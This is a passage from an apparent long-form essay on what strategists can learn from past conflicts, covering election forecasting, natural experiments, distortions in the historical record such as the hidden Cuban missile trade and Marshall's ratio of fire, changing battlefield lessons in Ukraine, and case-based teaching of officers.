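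Even so, nobody assigned the modern system to armies at random. An army that can use it probably also has capable junior officers, long training and soldiers who trust one another. Biddle's evidence is good reason to think that armies using the system fight better, but weaker reason to think that an army without those qualities could improve just by adopting the same manual.

### What twenty presidential elections can show

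The United States held 20 presidential elections between 1948 and 2024, and political scientists have built many models that forecast the result from economic conditions. One of the best known, Alan Abramowitz's "time for change" model, uses economic growth in the second quarter of the election year, the president's approval rating and whether the president's party has already held the White House for two terms. The incumbent party tends to do better when the economy is growing. But if the correlation between growth and the incumbent party's vote share were 0.6 across 20 elections, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be weak or strong.

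Forecasts are imprecise for the same reason. If a model fitted to 20 elections typically misses by three percentage points, its 95% range for the next one extends about 6.5 points either side of the forecast. Only four of the 20 winners (in 1956, 1964, 1972 and 1984) finished more than 6.5 points above half of the two-party vote. So the model could predict a landslide, but it could not confidently predict the winner of most elections.

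A formula fitted to past elections may also fail when conditions are new. In the second quarter of 2020 the pandemic shrank the American economy at an annual rate of about 30%, while relief payments raised people's disposable income. Such a formula would have predicted a historic defeat for Donald Trump if it used output, and a comfortable win if it used income. He lost with nearly 48% of the two-party vote. In earlier elections the two measures had usually moved together, so those years gave little indication of which one voters respond to.

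The success of economic models can't show that campaigns are unimportant, because both parties have run large, professional campaigns in all of these elections. If the two campaigns mostly cancel each other out, the result will follow the economy closely, even though a party that stopped campaigning might lose badly. Andrew Gelman and Gary King suggested in 1993 that the models work partly because campaigns inform voters about the conditions the models rely on. Campaigns can test individual messages in randomised trials, but no party will give up a presidential campaign to measure its total effect.

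### When chance makes the choice

A natural experiment occurs when chance settles something that people would normally decide, so researchers can use the result almost as if they had run an experiment. On 8 November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, and a bomb exploded near the speaker's platform 13 minutes later. His survival depended on details that had little to do with the state of Germany.

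Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this kind of luck in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). They collected nearly 300 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, about a fifth of which killed the leader, and compared the successful attempts with the failed ones. Countries where somebody tries to kill the leader differ from peaceful ones in many ways. But once an attacker has fired a shot or set off a bomb, a few centimetres or minutes often decide the result, so countries where the leader died should be similar on average to those where the leader survived an attempt. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect. There were also signs that assassinations intensified small conflicts.

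A failed assassination attempt may itself change a country, for example by giving the leader an excuse for repression. The study therefore compares killing a leader with trying and failing, not with leaving the leader alone. The 13 points are an average over very different countries, so they would be a poor guide to any single one.

Elections offer many more opportunities. When a candidate wins by a handful of votes, the weather or a traffic jam could have reversed the result, so the places where a party barely won should resemble those where it barely lost. David Lee made this comparison in 2008 for the United States House of Representatives and found that a party that narrowly won a seat got about eight percentage points more of the vote at the next election than one that had narrowly lost. Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon later found that the incumbent's party had won very close House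 races since the Second World War more often than expected by chance. The comparison is unfair if candidates can influence even the last few votes. Andrew Eggers and colleagues then checked more than 40,000 close races in several countries and found no similar pattern elsewhere, so the method generally seems sound.

In a 2015 study, Melissa Dell used close elections to examine the Mexican government's fight against drug traffickers under President Felipe Calderón. She compared towns where his party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Drug-related killings rose substantially after the narrow wins. Dell's explanation is that crackdowns weakened the traffickers who controlled a town, and rivals then fought to replace them. A government could use this result to decide whether to crack down, but it could rarely use a correlation between past policies and violence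 that way.

These methods suit questions in which chance has repeatedly affected something specific, such as who holds office, which party runs a town or which young men an army drafts by lottery, and in which the effect appears soon enough to measure. They are much less suited to the largest decisions, because governments decide deliberately whether to start a war, build a nuclear arsenal or join an alliance, usually after long study of their chances, and each makes such choices only a few times. A presidential election can be close enough to count as chance, as it was in 2000, when 537 votes in Florida decided the winner. But that is one election, and we can't tell from it what would have happened if either side had used a different strategy.

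## Errors, secrets and self-justification in the historical record

Natural experiments and statistical models both assume that somebody wrote down correctly what each side did and how it turned out. Some mistakes do little harm. Suppose a historian wants to know how many men an army typically loses in an attack, and each general's report misses the true figure by about 30%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 100 reports most of these random errors cancel, and the average is off by only about 3%. But suppose the generals also understate their losses by 10% to protect their reputations. The typical error of the average is now

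√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

where *b* is the systematic error that all the reports share, *σ* is the random error in a single report and *n* is the number of reports. With 100 reports it comes to 10.4%, and with 10,000 it is still 10.0%.

Random mistakes do not always cancel out. If someone coding a dataset of wars randomly swaps the winner and loser in one war out of ten, a true win rate of 80% will appear as about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, no matter how many wars the dataset includes. A historian who knows the error rate can correct for it, but to correct a systematic error, the historian has to find out what people hid or invented.

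### The missing trade in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy's only public promise was not to invade the island. That December the Saturday Evening Post printed an insider account in which the president "never lost his nerve", as Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) recounts. The account portrayed Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser who had wanted to trade American missiles abroad for the Soviet ones.

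Kennedy had made such a trade himself. The United States had Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, and on 27 October Khrushchev demanded their removal. That evening the president sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has collected the conflicting accounts of their meeting. In Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his assassination, he tells Dobrynin that there can be no quid pro quo, though the missiles will probably be gone soon anyway. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night, Robert Kennedy went further. He said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey and needed four or five months to remove the missiles, but could say nothing about it in public.

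Khrushchev described the exchange in memoirs published in 1974, but American officials went on denying that there had been a deal. In 1980 Bernstein used declassified minutes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* to show that Kennedy had made what Bernstein called a "hedged promise". The full admission came in January 1989, at a Moscow conference of veterans of the crisis from both sides. After Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* understated the deal, Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter, confessed that he had edited the book. Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Turkish missiles were part of the settlement, but Sorensen had cut this because it was still known only to the small group who had been in the room.

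The public story of the Cuban missile crisis suggested that an opponent will back down if a leader refuses to bargain and looks ready to fight. In fact, Kennedy combined a threat with a concession that Khrushchev had to keep secret. The threat may still have mattered, since in Dobrynin's cable Robert Kennedy also warns that the United States may bomb the missile bases. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked with Soviet records in the 1990s, concluded that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before Dobrynin's report reached him. If so, the trade may have made the retreat easier without causing it. Either way, a strategist who studied the crisis before 1989 had a wrong account of what Kennedy did.

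### Histories of the Second World War without the codebreakers

Like Sorensen, who concealed part of a bargain, the British government concealed one of the causes of its victories in the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house in England, read a large share of the messages German forces encrypted on Enigma machines. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Thousands of people kept the secret for almost thirty years, until F. W. Winterbotham, a former air intelligence officer, described it in *The Ultra Secret* in 1974.

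Historians writing before then could explain the war only by the causes they knew about. In the Atlantic they credited radar, air patrols, better escorts and equipment for locating submarines by their radio signals. All of these mattered, but from mid-1941 the British had also been steering convoys around submarines whose orders they could read. On land, leaving out the codebreaking often made commanders look more gifted. Field Marshal Montgomery's 1958 memoirs describe how he foresaw Rommel's attack at Alam Halfa, in Egypt, in August 1942, but do not mention that decrypted messages had revealed Rommel's intention about two weeks beforehand. Montgomery had already recognised the importance of the ridge there, so he deserves some of the credit, but readers in 1958 could not have known how much.

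The British also planted false explanations. Before attacking a supply convoy they had learned of through Ultra, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the convoy's crews to see, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. Some German officers suspected Italian traitors instead. These mistaken explanations could then enter German records, which a historian might have hoped to use as an independent check.

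The disclosure of Ultra also introduced errors. Winterbotham, writing largely from memory, claimed that Ultra had identified Coventry as the target of the November 1940 air raid several hours before the bombers arrived. Documents released later indicate that the British knew a large raid was coming but were unsure where. Ultra's effect on the war remained hard to measure even with the new evidence. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought the war would have lasted about two years longer without it, but this is a counterfactual judgment.

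### The German generals write their own history

Between 1945 and 1961 the US Army's Historical Division had former German officers write thousands of studies of the campaigns they had lost. According to *Schlussbetrachtung*, the concluding chapter of Esther-Julia Howell's study of the project, the Americans in charge were mostly younger and more junior than the generals, and few had held a large command, so they found it hard to judge the studies. From the early summer of 1946, short of qualified staff, they let committees of senior Germans check and amend the manuscripts. Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff until 1942, later ran the group that controlled the whole project.

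Halder and his colleagues gave the writers agreed wording that presented the officer corps as apolitical, denied its part in war crimes and blamed Hitler alone for the defeat. The generals could see the German military files, but civilian historians could not until the end of the 1950s, so the generals had the authority of both witnesses and archivists. Halder's wartime diary would have helped correct their account. On 3 July 1941, less than two weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, he wrote that the campaign had practically been won.

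The number of studies made the case for blaming Hitler look stronger than it was, because the officers did not reach that judgment independently. They compared memories in the same camps and then sent their drafts through the same committees. As with battles within a war, their errors were so highly correlated that the effective sample size was tiny.

The studies went to American military schools, the CIA and NATO's headquarters in Europe. A committee of former German officers prepared one of them, the Department of the Army's *Russian Combat Methods in World War II* (1950), in a camp at Neustadt. Howell found that the American editors of such pamphlets generally left anti-Slavic passages unchanged, and that the generals' picture of a heroic defence against barbarous hordes fitted what many American officers already believed about Russia. This encouraged readers to attribute Soviet victories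 to numbers and weather, and to overlook Soviet planning and deception.

The effect on doctrine is harder to trace. The historian Robert Hutchinson argues, in a 2014 article quoted in the German forum thread *Historische Rolle von Halder und seine Bewertung*, that the officers greatly influenced the US Army's postwar planning, including its ideas on defence in depth, until the spread of battlefield nuclear weapons made those ideas seem irrelevant. Interest had revived by 1980, when American officers invited two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, to a war game about defending West Germany. Their tactical advice may well have been good, since they had fought Soviet tanks and the Americans had not. The generals were least reliable about why Germany lost, the part of their testimony that matters most for strategy.

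### Numbers that nobody collected

The generals distorted real events, but S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist who became an army historian, may have invented a measurement. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen, and on average about 15%, fired their weapons in any given battle. He said this came from interviews with about 400 rifle companies soon after they fought. The Infantry School at Fort Benning, which trained the army's infantry officers, made the book required reading, and Marshall took credit for changes in training. By the Korean War, he reported, more than half the men were firing.

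Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, looked for the data behind Marshall's ratio of fire. By Marshall's own account, each company took two to four days to interview. Even at two days each, interviewing 400 companies would have taken him until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended and about when he was writing the book. His assistant, John Westover, who was present at most of the interviews, did not remember him ever asking who had fired. His surviving notebooks contain no sign of the calculations. According to American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* (1989), the official history of the battle for Makin Island, the one fight Marshall certainly investigated by his own method, includes a complaint that the troops fired too much.

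For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), Chambers interviewed an officer who had escorted Marshall in Korea. The officer recalled that questions about firing came up only in passing and that Marshall took few notes. Chambers thinks Marshall's firing figure was "probably a guess". Marshall's defenders correctly point out that few people talked to as many soldiers as he did, but he could not have derived a percentage from those conversations without counting the answers.

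Wartime reports by British and Canadian specialists, who questioned officers and men from more than 100 rifle companies about their weapons between June 1944 and May 1945, provide an independent check on Marshall's claim. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, found no sign in these reports of large numbers of men refusing to fight. When Canadian officers complained about shooting, it was generally that there was too much of it. Engen admits that the lack of such evidence does not prove Marshall wrong, and some American wartime reports did mention men who failed to fire, so Marshall may have noticed a real problem in some units. But even perfect data would not have supported his explanation that ordinary people had an inner resistance to killing, because soldiers who had orders to hold their fire or could not see the enemy would also have counted as non-firers.

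Respected historians repeated the figure, including John Keegan, Max Hastings, Russell Weigley and Richard Holmes. Marshall was the only source for all of them, so a student who found the figure in four of their books might have wrongly thought it well established. The mistake also affected training. Spiller told American Heritage about a new American lieutenant in Vietnam in 1971 whose patrol walked into an ambush. The experienced South Vietnamese soldiers took cover, but the lieutenant jumped up and emptied his rifle because his instructors had told him that only a quarter of the men would fire and that he must set an example.

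### Plots called off and attacks that never came

Marshall's claim was at least in a book that others could check, but many strategic decisions leave no record. Powell and Thyne's list of coups includes only overt attempts, about half of which succeeded. Suppose that plotters begin 100 conspiracies, call off 60 because the prospects look poor, attempt the other 40, and succeed in 20. The list will show a 50% success rate, but someone joining a conspiracy at the start has only a 20% chance of success. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, because only the cases that lasted long enough to become visible can be studied.

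In September 1938 a group of German officers, including Halder, prepared to overthrow Hitler if he went to war over Czechoslovakia. They dropped the plan when Britain and France gave him the territory he wanted at Munich. Most of the evidence for the plot comes from people who survived the war and had strong reasons to show that they had opposed Hitler. Historians therefore have to rely on especially unreliable testimony to judge how serious the plot was and whether it could have worked.

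Successful deterrence is just as hard to see. When a government threatens retaliation and no attack follows, the threat may have worked, or the other side may never have meant to attack. In the 1980s, Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled 54 cases in which one state tried to deter an attack on another. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein reviewed the list and rejected most of the cases, often because they saw no good evidence that anyone had planned to attack. Both teams studied the same events but lacked a record of intentions, which governments seldom write down and almost never publish. Failed deterrence, by contrast, produces a war, which every list includes.

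### What opening the archives corrected

Historians can reply that they do uncover errors and secrets. Archives open, participants talk more freely as they age, and researchers can compare accounts from rival sides. All of this happened with the missile crisis. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Robert Kennedy had feared a military takeover in Washington. Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, insisted that no such danger existed. Dobrynin's cable, written the night he met Kennedy, mentions only generals who were "itching for a fight", so Khrushchev had probably embellished the remark. Sorensen and Dobrynin, who had served opposing governments, gave the same account of the trade. Their agreement is far better evidence than that of four historians who copied a figure from Marshall.

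The corrections took decades. Sorensen confessed 26 years after the missile crisis, and Dobrynin's cable appeared in English five years after that. Ultra stayed secret for 29 years after the war. Spiller published his critique 41 years after *Men Against Fire* and a decade after Marshall's death. Leaks and inquiries are sometimes faster. The Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, reached newspapers in 1971, during the war, and a British inquiry published many internal documents about the 2003 invasion of Iraq in 2016.

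Archives are also incomplete. Khrushchev tried to put the missile trade in writing, and Kennedy refused, according to Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). If Moscow had destroyed Dobrynin's cable and Sorensen had kept quiet, historians might still be guessing about the trade. Governments also choose what to release. When Russia opened some of its papers on the crisis, the Cold War International History Project, a research programme in Washington, noted that the release lacked file locations and left out the Soviet foreign minister's report of his meeting with Kennedy.

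Old accounts often persist after they have been corrected. *Thirteen Days* popularised the story that President Kennedy, on his brother's advice, cleverly ignored Khrushchev's second letter, which demanded the removal of the Jupiter missiles, and answered only the milder first one. White House recordings show that he preferred to negotiate over the Jupiters rather than risk nuclear war for obsolete missiles, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Embassy Moscow* (2013). Yet History News Network found that a later writer still gave Robert Kennedy the leading role. A Canadian newspaper column repeated Marshall's claim in 2011, and a retired American officer republished several of the German generals' studies in the 1990s without warning readers how they came to be written.

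### What a learner inherits

Errors like these can teach a model the wrong move. A model trained by behaviour cloning on accounts of the missile crisis published before 1989 would see a refusal to trade followed by victory, and would learn to refuse trades. More accounts of the same kind would make it more confident. Imitating the recorded choices more accurately would not help, because the accounts left out the leader's decision to trade.

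A learner, human or machine, that reads the whole published record is better off than one that reads a single memoir, because the record now includes Spiller's article and Dobrynin's cable. To benefit, it has to weigh sources by who could have known what and who had a reason to lie. If it simply follows the most common version, it will favor the earlier account, which was retold thousands of times in the decades before these sources appeared. Researchers also suspect that writing on international relations dwells on escalation, which would bias the record further.

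Careful reading cannot recover secrets that nobody has disclosed. If disclosure typically takes thirty years, much of the published history of conflicts since the mid-1990s, including the war in Ukraine, has yet to be corrected. Historians have checked older cases most thoroughly, but those cases involved different weapons, states and alliances.

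## How long lessons from past conflicts stay true

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days, mainly with aircraft and tanks, and its army concluded that tanks could attack with little help from infantry or artillery. Egypt learned from the same war and gave its infantry portable anti-tank missiles, with anti-aircraft missiles to protect the soldiers from Israeli aircraft. On 8 October 1973 those soldiers stopped an Israeli tank counterattack. The Israeli air force then spent years working out how to counter anti-aircraft missiles, and in June 1982 it destroyed most of Syria's batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley within hours.

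Nonstationarity is change over time in the process that produces outcomes, which makes old cases misleading guides to new ones. New technology, such as the portable missile, is one source, and new political conditions are another. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. They linked the change to Western governments attaching more conditions to aid after the Cold War. The third source is opponents who study the same cases and prepare a counter, as Egypt did. Unlike the other two, this source depends on people studying history, and opponents have most reason to prepare against whatever worked best last time.

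It is often hard to tell why a lesson has stopped being true. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson reported in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) that states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but won less and less often in the twentieth. They blamed mechanisation, arguing that soldiers who travel in vehicles learn little about the people around them. But nationalism and foreign support for insurgents grew over the same period and could also explain the decline.

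### How many old wars to average

Suppose a tactic wins about half the time, but its win rate drifts in one direction by one percentage point per war. A general wants to know the rate for the next war and averages the last *n*. The average contains random noise, which shrinks as *n* grows. It is also stale, because the typical war in the window is (*n* + 1)/2 wars old. The typical error from both together is

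√(0.25/*n* + (0.01 × (*n* + 1)/2)²)

| Wars averaged | Noise (points) | Staleness (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.4 | 3.0 | 22.6 |
| 17 | 12.1 | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 25.5 | 26.5 |

The estimate is most accurate when it uses only the latest 17 of the 95 wars on the Correlates of War list, or about 32 years of wars at the historical pace. Even then, it is typically off by 15 points, three times the error that all 95 wars would give if nothing ever changed.

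The drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the error. A historian who knew that the drift was steady could instead fit a straight line to past wars and extend it by one war. This would remove the error from outdated cases but add noise, because the slope is uncertain too. With 50 wars, about as many as such a drift could span before the rate reached 0% or 100%, the forecast would still miss by about 14 points.

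Real change is probably less regular than this. A tactic may work for decades and then fail in one battle. The best window of past cases then starts at that battle, but a general needs several more wars to be sure that the tactic has stopped working.

### Whether the causes of war stay the same

Early studies from the Correlates of War project found that the causes of war differed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Later scholars on the project wanted one general model and were wary of dividing history into periods after the fact. Jenke and Gelpi (2017), in *Theme and Variations*, tested the general model by fitting it to some cases and scoring its predictions on others, a method called out-of-sample cross-validation. They concluded that the causes change substantially from one era to another and warned particularly against applying Cold War findings to other periods. Much of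 what scholars believe about deterrence and nuclear crises comes from the Cold War.

In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a highly accurate model of political instability, which singled out partial democracies with factional politics as the countries most at risk. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2020) found that the model's accuracy varied substantially over time. It was highest in the years that Goldstone's team had set aside for testing the model, and relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline, and Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the drivers of instability are not constant. Because outbreaks of instability are rare, chance may account for part of the drop. Still, the model became less reliable after passing a fair test on unseen cases, so passing such a test does not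 show how long a model will stay accurate.

Both studies concern when conflicts start. Evidence on how armies win them has to come from the fighting itself.

### What might be constant

The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz compared war to a chameleon in *On War* (1832) because it changes somewhat from case to case. He thought war always combined violent passion, chance and political purpose. Officers now usually distinguish between the nature of war, which is permanent, and its character, which changes with weapons and societies. The permanent part is a useful warning against plans that ignore politics or assume that everything will go right. But it is too general to help a commander decide when to attack or to be disproved by any battle.

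Stephen Biddle argues more specifically that the modern system's principles of dispersal, cover and cooperation between different arms have held since about 1917, whatever the weapons. If he is right, a student of land warfare can treat more than a century of battles as evidence about one process, a much longer window than 17 wars.

Biddle (2023) applied this to Ukraine, arguing that the war as fought made a weaker case for radical military change than many people assumed. SIWPS, Columbia University's institute for the study of war and peace, summarised his longer essay that year as saying that both sides had already changed their methods in ways that greatly reduced the net effect of new equipment, so the results looked more like those of the world wars.

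### What drones changed in Ukraine

*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, agreed with Biddle about drones. It argued that people still piloted most drones, that the drones were not broadly networked, and that their small size kept their effects local. The last two reasons have since weakened, though people still make most of the decisions. Ukraine's Delta software now combines drone feeds with data from other sensors into one shared picture. Ukraine also has what Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, calls mid-strike drones, which hit depots, command posts and roads 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front.

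Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues that the war in Ukraine now meets the definition of a revolution because established ways of fighting no longer produce the results armies expect. Precision used to be expensive, so Western armies bought small numbers of excellent weapons. Ukraine reportedly made 4 million drones in 2025, and by his account drone units, with 20% of the personnel, inflict over 80% of enemy casualties. Controlling the sky with fighter aircraft no longer protects troops from drones flying a few dozen metres above them.

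Ukraine's 2023 offensive is a clear case of an old method failing. Ukrainian troops had trained for the standard Western attack, which concentrates tanks, infantry and artillery at one point to surprise the enemy and break through. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) explains why this has become difficult. Drones and other sensors reveal the attackers as they assemble, and defenders lay mines in their path. Long-range precision weapons then hit the equipment the attack most depends on, such as mine-clearing vehicles, often before it reaches the front. Troops who get through run short of supplies because the defenders target the trucks behind them. By 2025 Russian soldiers were mostly advancing in groups of two to five, hiding under thermal sheeting while a commander guided them by drone.

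Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, reject the idea of a drone revolution, which they had supported a year earlier. They compare drones to medieval cavalry. In their account, knights dominated because the Roman state, which had trained disciplined infantry, had collapsed, and lost their advantage when the Swiss rebuilt such infantry. They argue that drones likewise thrive in Ukraine because Russia could neither coordinate its forces nor control the air, and that an army moving quickly under air cover would overrun the drone operators and their launch sites.

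Nobody has seen two armies of that quality fight with drones, so this could be true. But it is hard to test, because almost any army that loses heavily to drones can be called badly led afterwards. Ukraine's army also failed in 2023, although, like Russia's, it lacked control of the air.

The fighting in 2026 is a better test. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, described in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) how Ukrainian armoured vehicles were operating in and near the zone 15 to 25 kilometres from the front where drones make any movement dangerous. In one March attack they got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions. The institute called bringing such vehicles so close "categorically impossible in 2025". The Ukrainians had spent months destroying air defences and supply trucks, then gained temporary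 control of the low-altitude air in the places they meant to attack.

In September 2026 Ukraine launched a larger attack near Lyman, Operation Vivaldi. By mid-October it had retaken 107 square miles, according to the Ukrainian commander quoted in Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026). In the same article, the analyst George Barros said the operation showed that heavy vehicles could move again if an army prepared the ground properly. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) found nothing new in the operation, based on videos that both sides published. Small groups infiltrated on foot after months of preparation, and the advance was 10 to 15 kilometres deep, which is typical of this stage of the war.

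The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Barros was talking about whether armoured vehicles can take part in a local attack, and Meduza about whether an army can break through and keep advancing, which neither side has managed. Barros also noted that the corps involved was one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources, so other units may not be able to do the same.

The 2026 attacks support Biddle on the general principle. Ukraine made progress by dispersing its troops, suppressing the defenders and combining different arms, much as armies learned to do in 1917 and 1918. But almost all the details have changed. The dangerous zone is many times deeper, drones do much of the work that artillery used to do, and preparation takes months. A planner who had learned only the principle from the old battles would have known what an attack needs, but could still have planned the failed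 offensive of 2023.

### Opponents who learn too

Soldiers who took part in Operation Vivaldi credit a new tactic, which they refuse to describe because they want to use it again. They have good reason to expect the enemy to adapt quickly. Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, was very accurate when Ukraine first fired it, but Russian forces learned to jam the signals. Ukrainian reports covering nearly 3,000 shells put the hit rate at 55% in January 2023 and 6% that August, according to Kyiv Post, though the data for the later months were incomplete. Isegoria's blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) describes a faster decline, quoting Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, who told Congress that the rate fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks and that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks. Ukrainian artillery commanders told reporters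 that their army had stopped using the shells (The Japan Times, 2024).

If the hit rate fell steadily from 55% to 6% and gunners fired at an even pace, the average over all 3,000 shells would be about 30%. The random error in that figure would be less than one percentage point, but anyone who relied on it in September would have overestimated the hit rate by about 24 points. More data would not help if the enemy had already changed the conditions they describe.

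Methods have lasted somewhat longer than individual weapons. In early 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubikon began hunting Ukrainian supply vehicles far behind the front, and by the middle of the year Russia had developed a method of attack based on this. Ukraine began killing Rubikon's operators by August, and by early 2026 the unit was much less effective. Russia also began fitting large numbers of its drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which extended the drones' range in January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Ukraine restricted Russia's use of the terminals in February. The institute expects Ukraine's present advantage to last only until Russia innovates again.

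Russian forces took 1,874 square miles in 2025. A forecaster who extended that pace through October 2026 would have expected them to take about 1,560 more, but they took 46.

Each side also learns by copying. Watling found that Russia had reduced Ukraine's advantage in drones by imitating its tactics, and that Ukraine had made this easier by relying on fewer kinds of weapon. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) connects this process to the Red Queen effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

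AlphaGo Zero also faced an opponent that kept improving, since it played against itself. It kept up because each improvement came with thousands of new games against the improved opponent. Someone learning from past wars has only records of opponents who have since changed how they fight.

### Why the sizes of wars can look stable

All this change is compatible with Clauset's model of an unchanging distribution of war sizes. Suppose that the number of deaths in a war grows at a constant proportional rate *g*, and that the war has a constant chance *h* of ending in any month. It lasts longer than *t* months with probability *e*^(−*ht*), and by then the death toll has multiplied by *e*^(*gt*). The probability that a war kills more than *x* people is therefore proportional to *x*^(−*h*/*g*), which is a power law with

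*α* = 1 + *h*/*g*

Clauset's estimate of 1.53 for *α* would make *h*/*g* about 0.53. A new weapon that doubled the speed of killing and also made wars end twice as fast would leave *α* unchanged. The formula does not include who wins or how. Real wars do not grow this smoothly, but the example shows how war sizes can follow a stable pattern while tactics change completely.

The same caution applies to Biddle's observation that results in Ukraine resemble those of the world wars. If each side keeps countering the other's inventions, the front will move slowly and casualties will stay high, whether the armies still use the methods of 1917 or have had to replace them.

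## Teaching officers and diplomats from past cases

Because the tactics in old battles go out of date, staff colleges use those battles mainly to give officers practice in making decisions. The best-known exercise is the staff ride, in which officers study a past campaign and then walk the ground where it took place. Major Eben Swift introduced it at Fort Leavenworth in 1906, according to the U.S. Army's *Virtual Staff Rides Take Leaders to Battlefields*.

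Before a staff ride, officers read about the campaign. The Government of Canada's *The Staff Ride* advises instructors to hand out questions during this reading so that everyone arrives ready to discuss them. At Gettysburg, the group might stand where Robert E. Lee watched Pickett's Charge fail, look across about three-quarters of a mile of open fields, and argue about what Lee knew that afternoon and what else he could have done. Afterwards they work out what the visit added to their reading, in anything from a short summary to months of further study.

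Clausewitz described a similar discipline, critical analysis, in *On War*. The student establishes the facts, traces effects to their causes, and then judges the means the commander chose, which requires considering the alternatives. In the summer of 1796, Napoleon Bonaparte abandoned his siege of Mantua to meet an Austrian relief army and beat it in the field. Admirers thought this brilliant. Clausewitz pointed out that Bonaparte could have stayed and fought from fortified lines around the city, a method so unfashionable that nobody considered it. He thought Mantua would have fallen in about a week, whereas it held out for another six months. We can't check whether he was right, but a student who looked only at the victory would not have considered this alternative.

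The historian Jon Sumida argues in *The Clausewitzian Ideal and Its Implications* that Clausewitz wanted readers to re-enact the commander's decision in their own minds. On this account, much of a commander's judgment is unconscious and can be trained by experience but not by rules, with a realistic enough reconstruction as the next best thing. Each campaign studied this way would give the student something like an extra episode of experience, except that the student never finds out how a different choice would have turned out.

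Instructors who use decision-forcing cases hold back the ending, because it is hard to re-enact a decision when you already know how the battle ended. Acquisition Talk's *Bruce Gudmundsson on learning by decision-forcing cases* (2019) describes how Gudmundsson, who held the Case Method Chair at the Marine Corps University for ten years, puts students in the position of one person in the case. He lectures on the background, shows them the terrain or the technology, and stops at critical moments to ask, "what would you do?" According to POGO's *Program Helps Marine Officers Develop Decision-Making Skills* (2016), instructors were by then using the method with newly commissioned Marine officers, whose other training mostly taught them to carry out set procedures.

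Instructors disagree about when to reveal what really happened. Some wait several days, and a few never tell the class because they want to awaken curiosity rather than satisfy it (Gudmundsson, 2021). Knowing the outcome can also mislead students. Suppose the real commander chose the better of two plans, and that plan wins 60% of the time. There is still a 40% chance that it failed, and students who judge it by its result would then learn the wrong lesson.

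### The lists of Neustadt and May

The best-known method for civilian officials comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), which Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government wrote to help future policy makers avoid false analogies. Officials first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. When somebody compares the situation to a past event, officials list the likenesses and differences. May advised against relying on an analogy unless staff could name at least three points of likeness and difference, according to *A Framework for Foresight* in War on the Rocks.

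The presumptions matter because they are easy to mistake for facts. In the summer of 1979 American intelligence identified a Soviet brigade in Cuba. The Carter administration presumed that it was new and protested publicly, which damaged the prospects of an arms treaty then before the Senate. Soviet troops had been there since the early 1960s, and Washington had forgotten about them. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, later called this a "very costly lapse in memory", according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books. If officials had written "the brigade is new" in a list of presumptions, someone might have checked the files.

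### What experiments on case teaching found

The most direct experiments on learning strategy from cases were done with negotiators, many of them business students. A typical strategy taught in this research is the contingent contract. Suppose a theatre owner expects a show to sell half its seats and the producer expects it to sell out. They could compromise on a fee, but both would prefer a deal in which the producer earns more if the show sells well and less if it does not, because each expects to gain from it.

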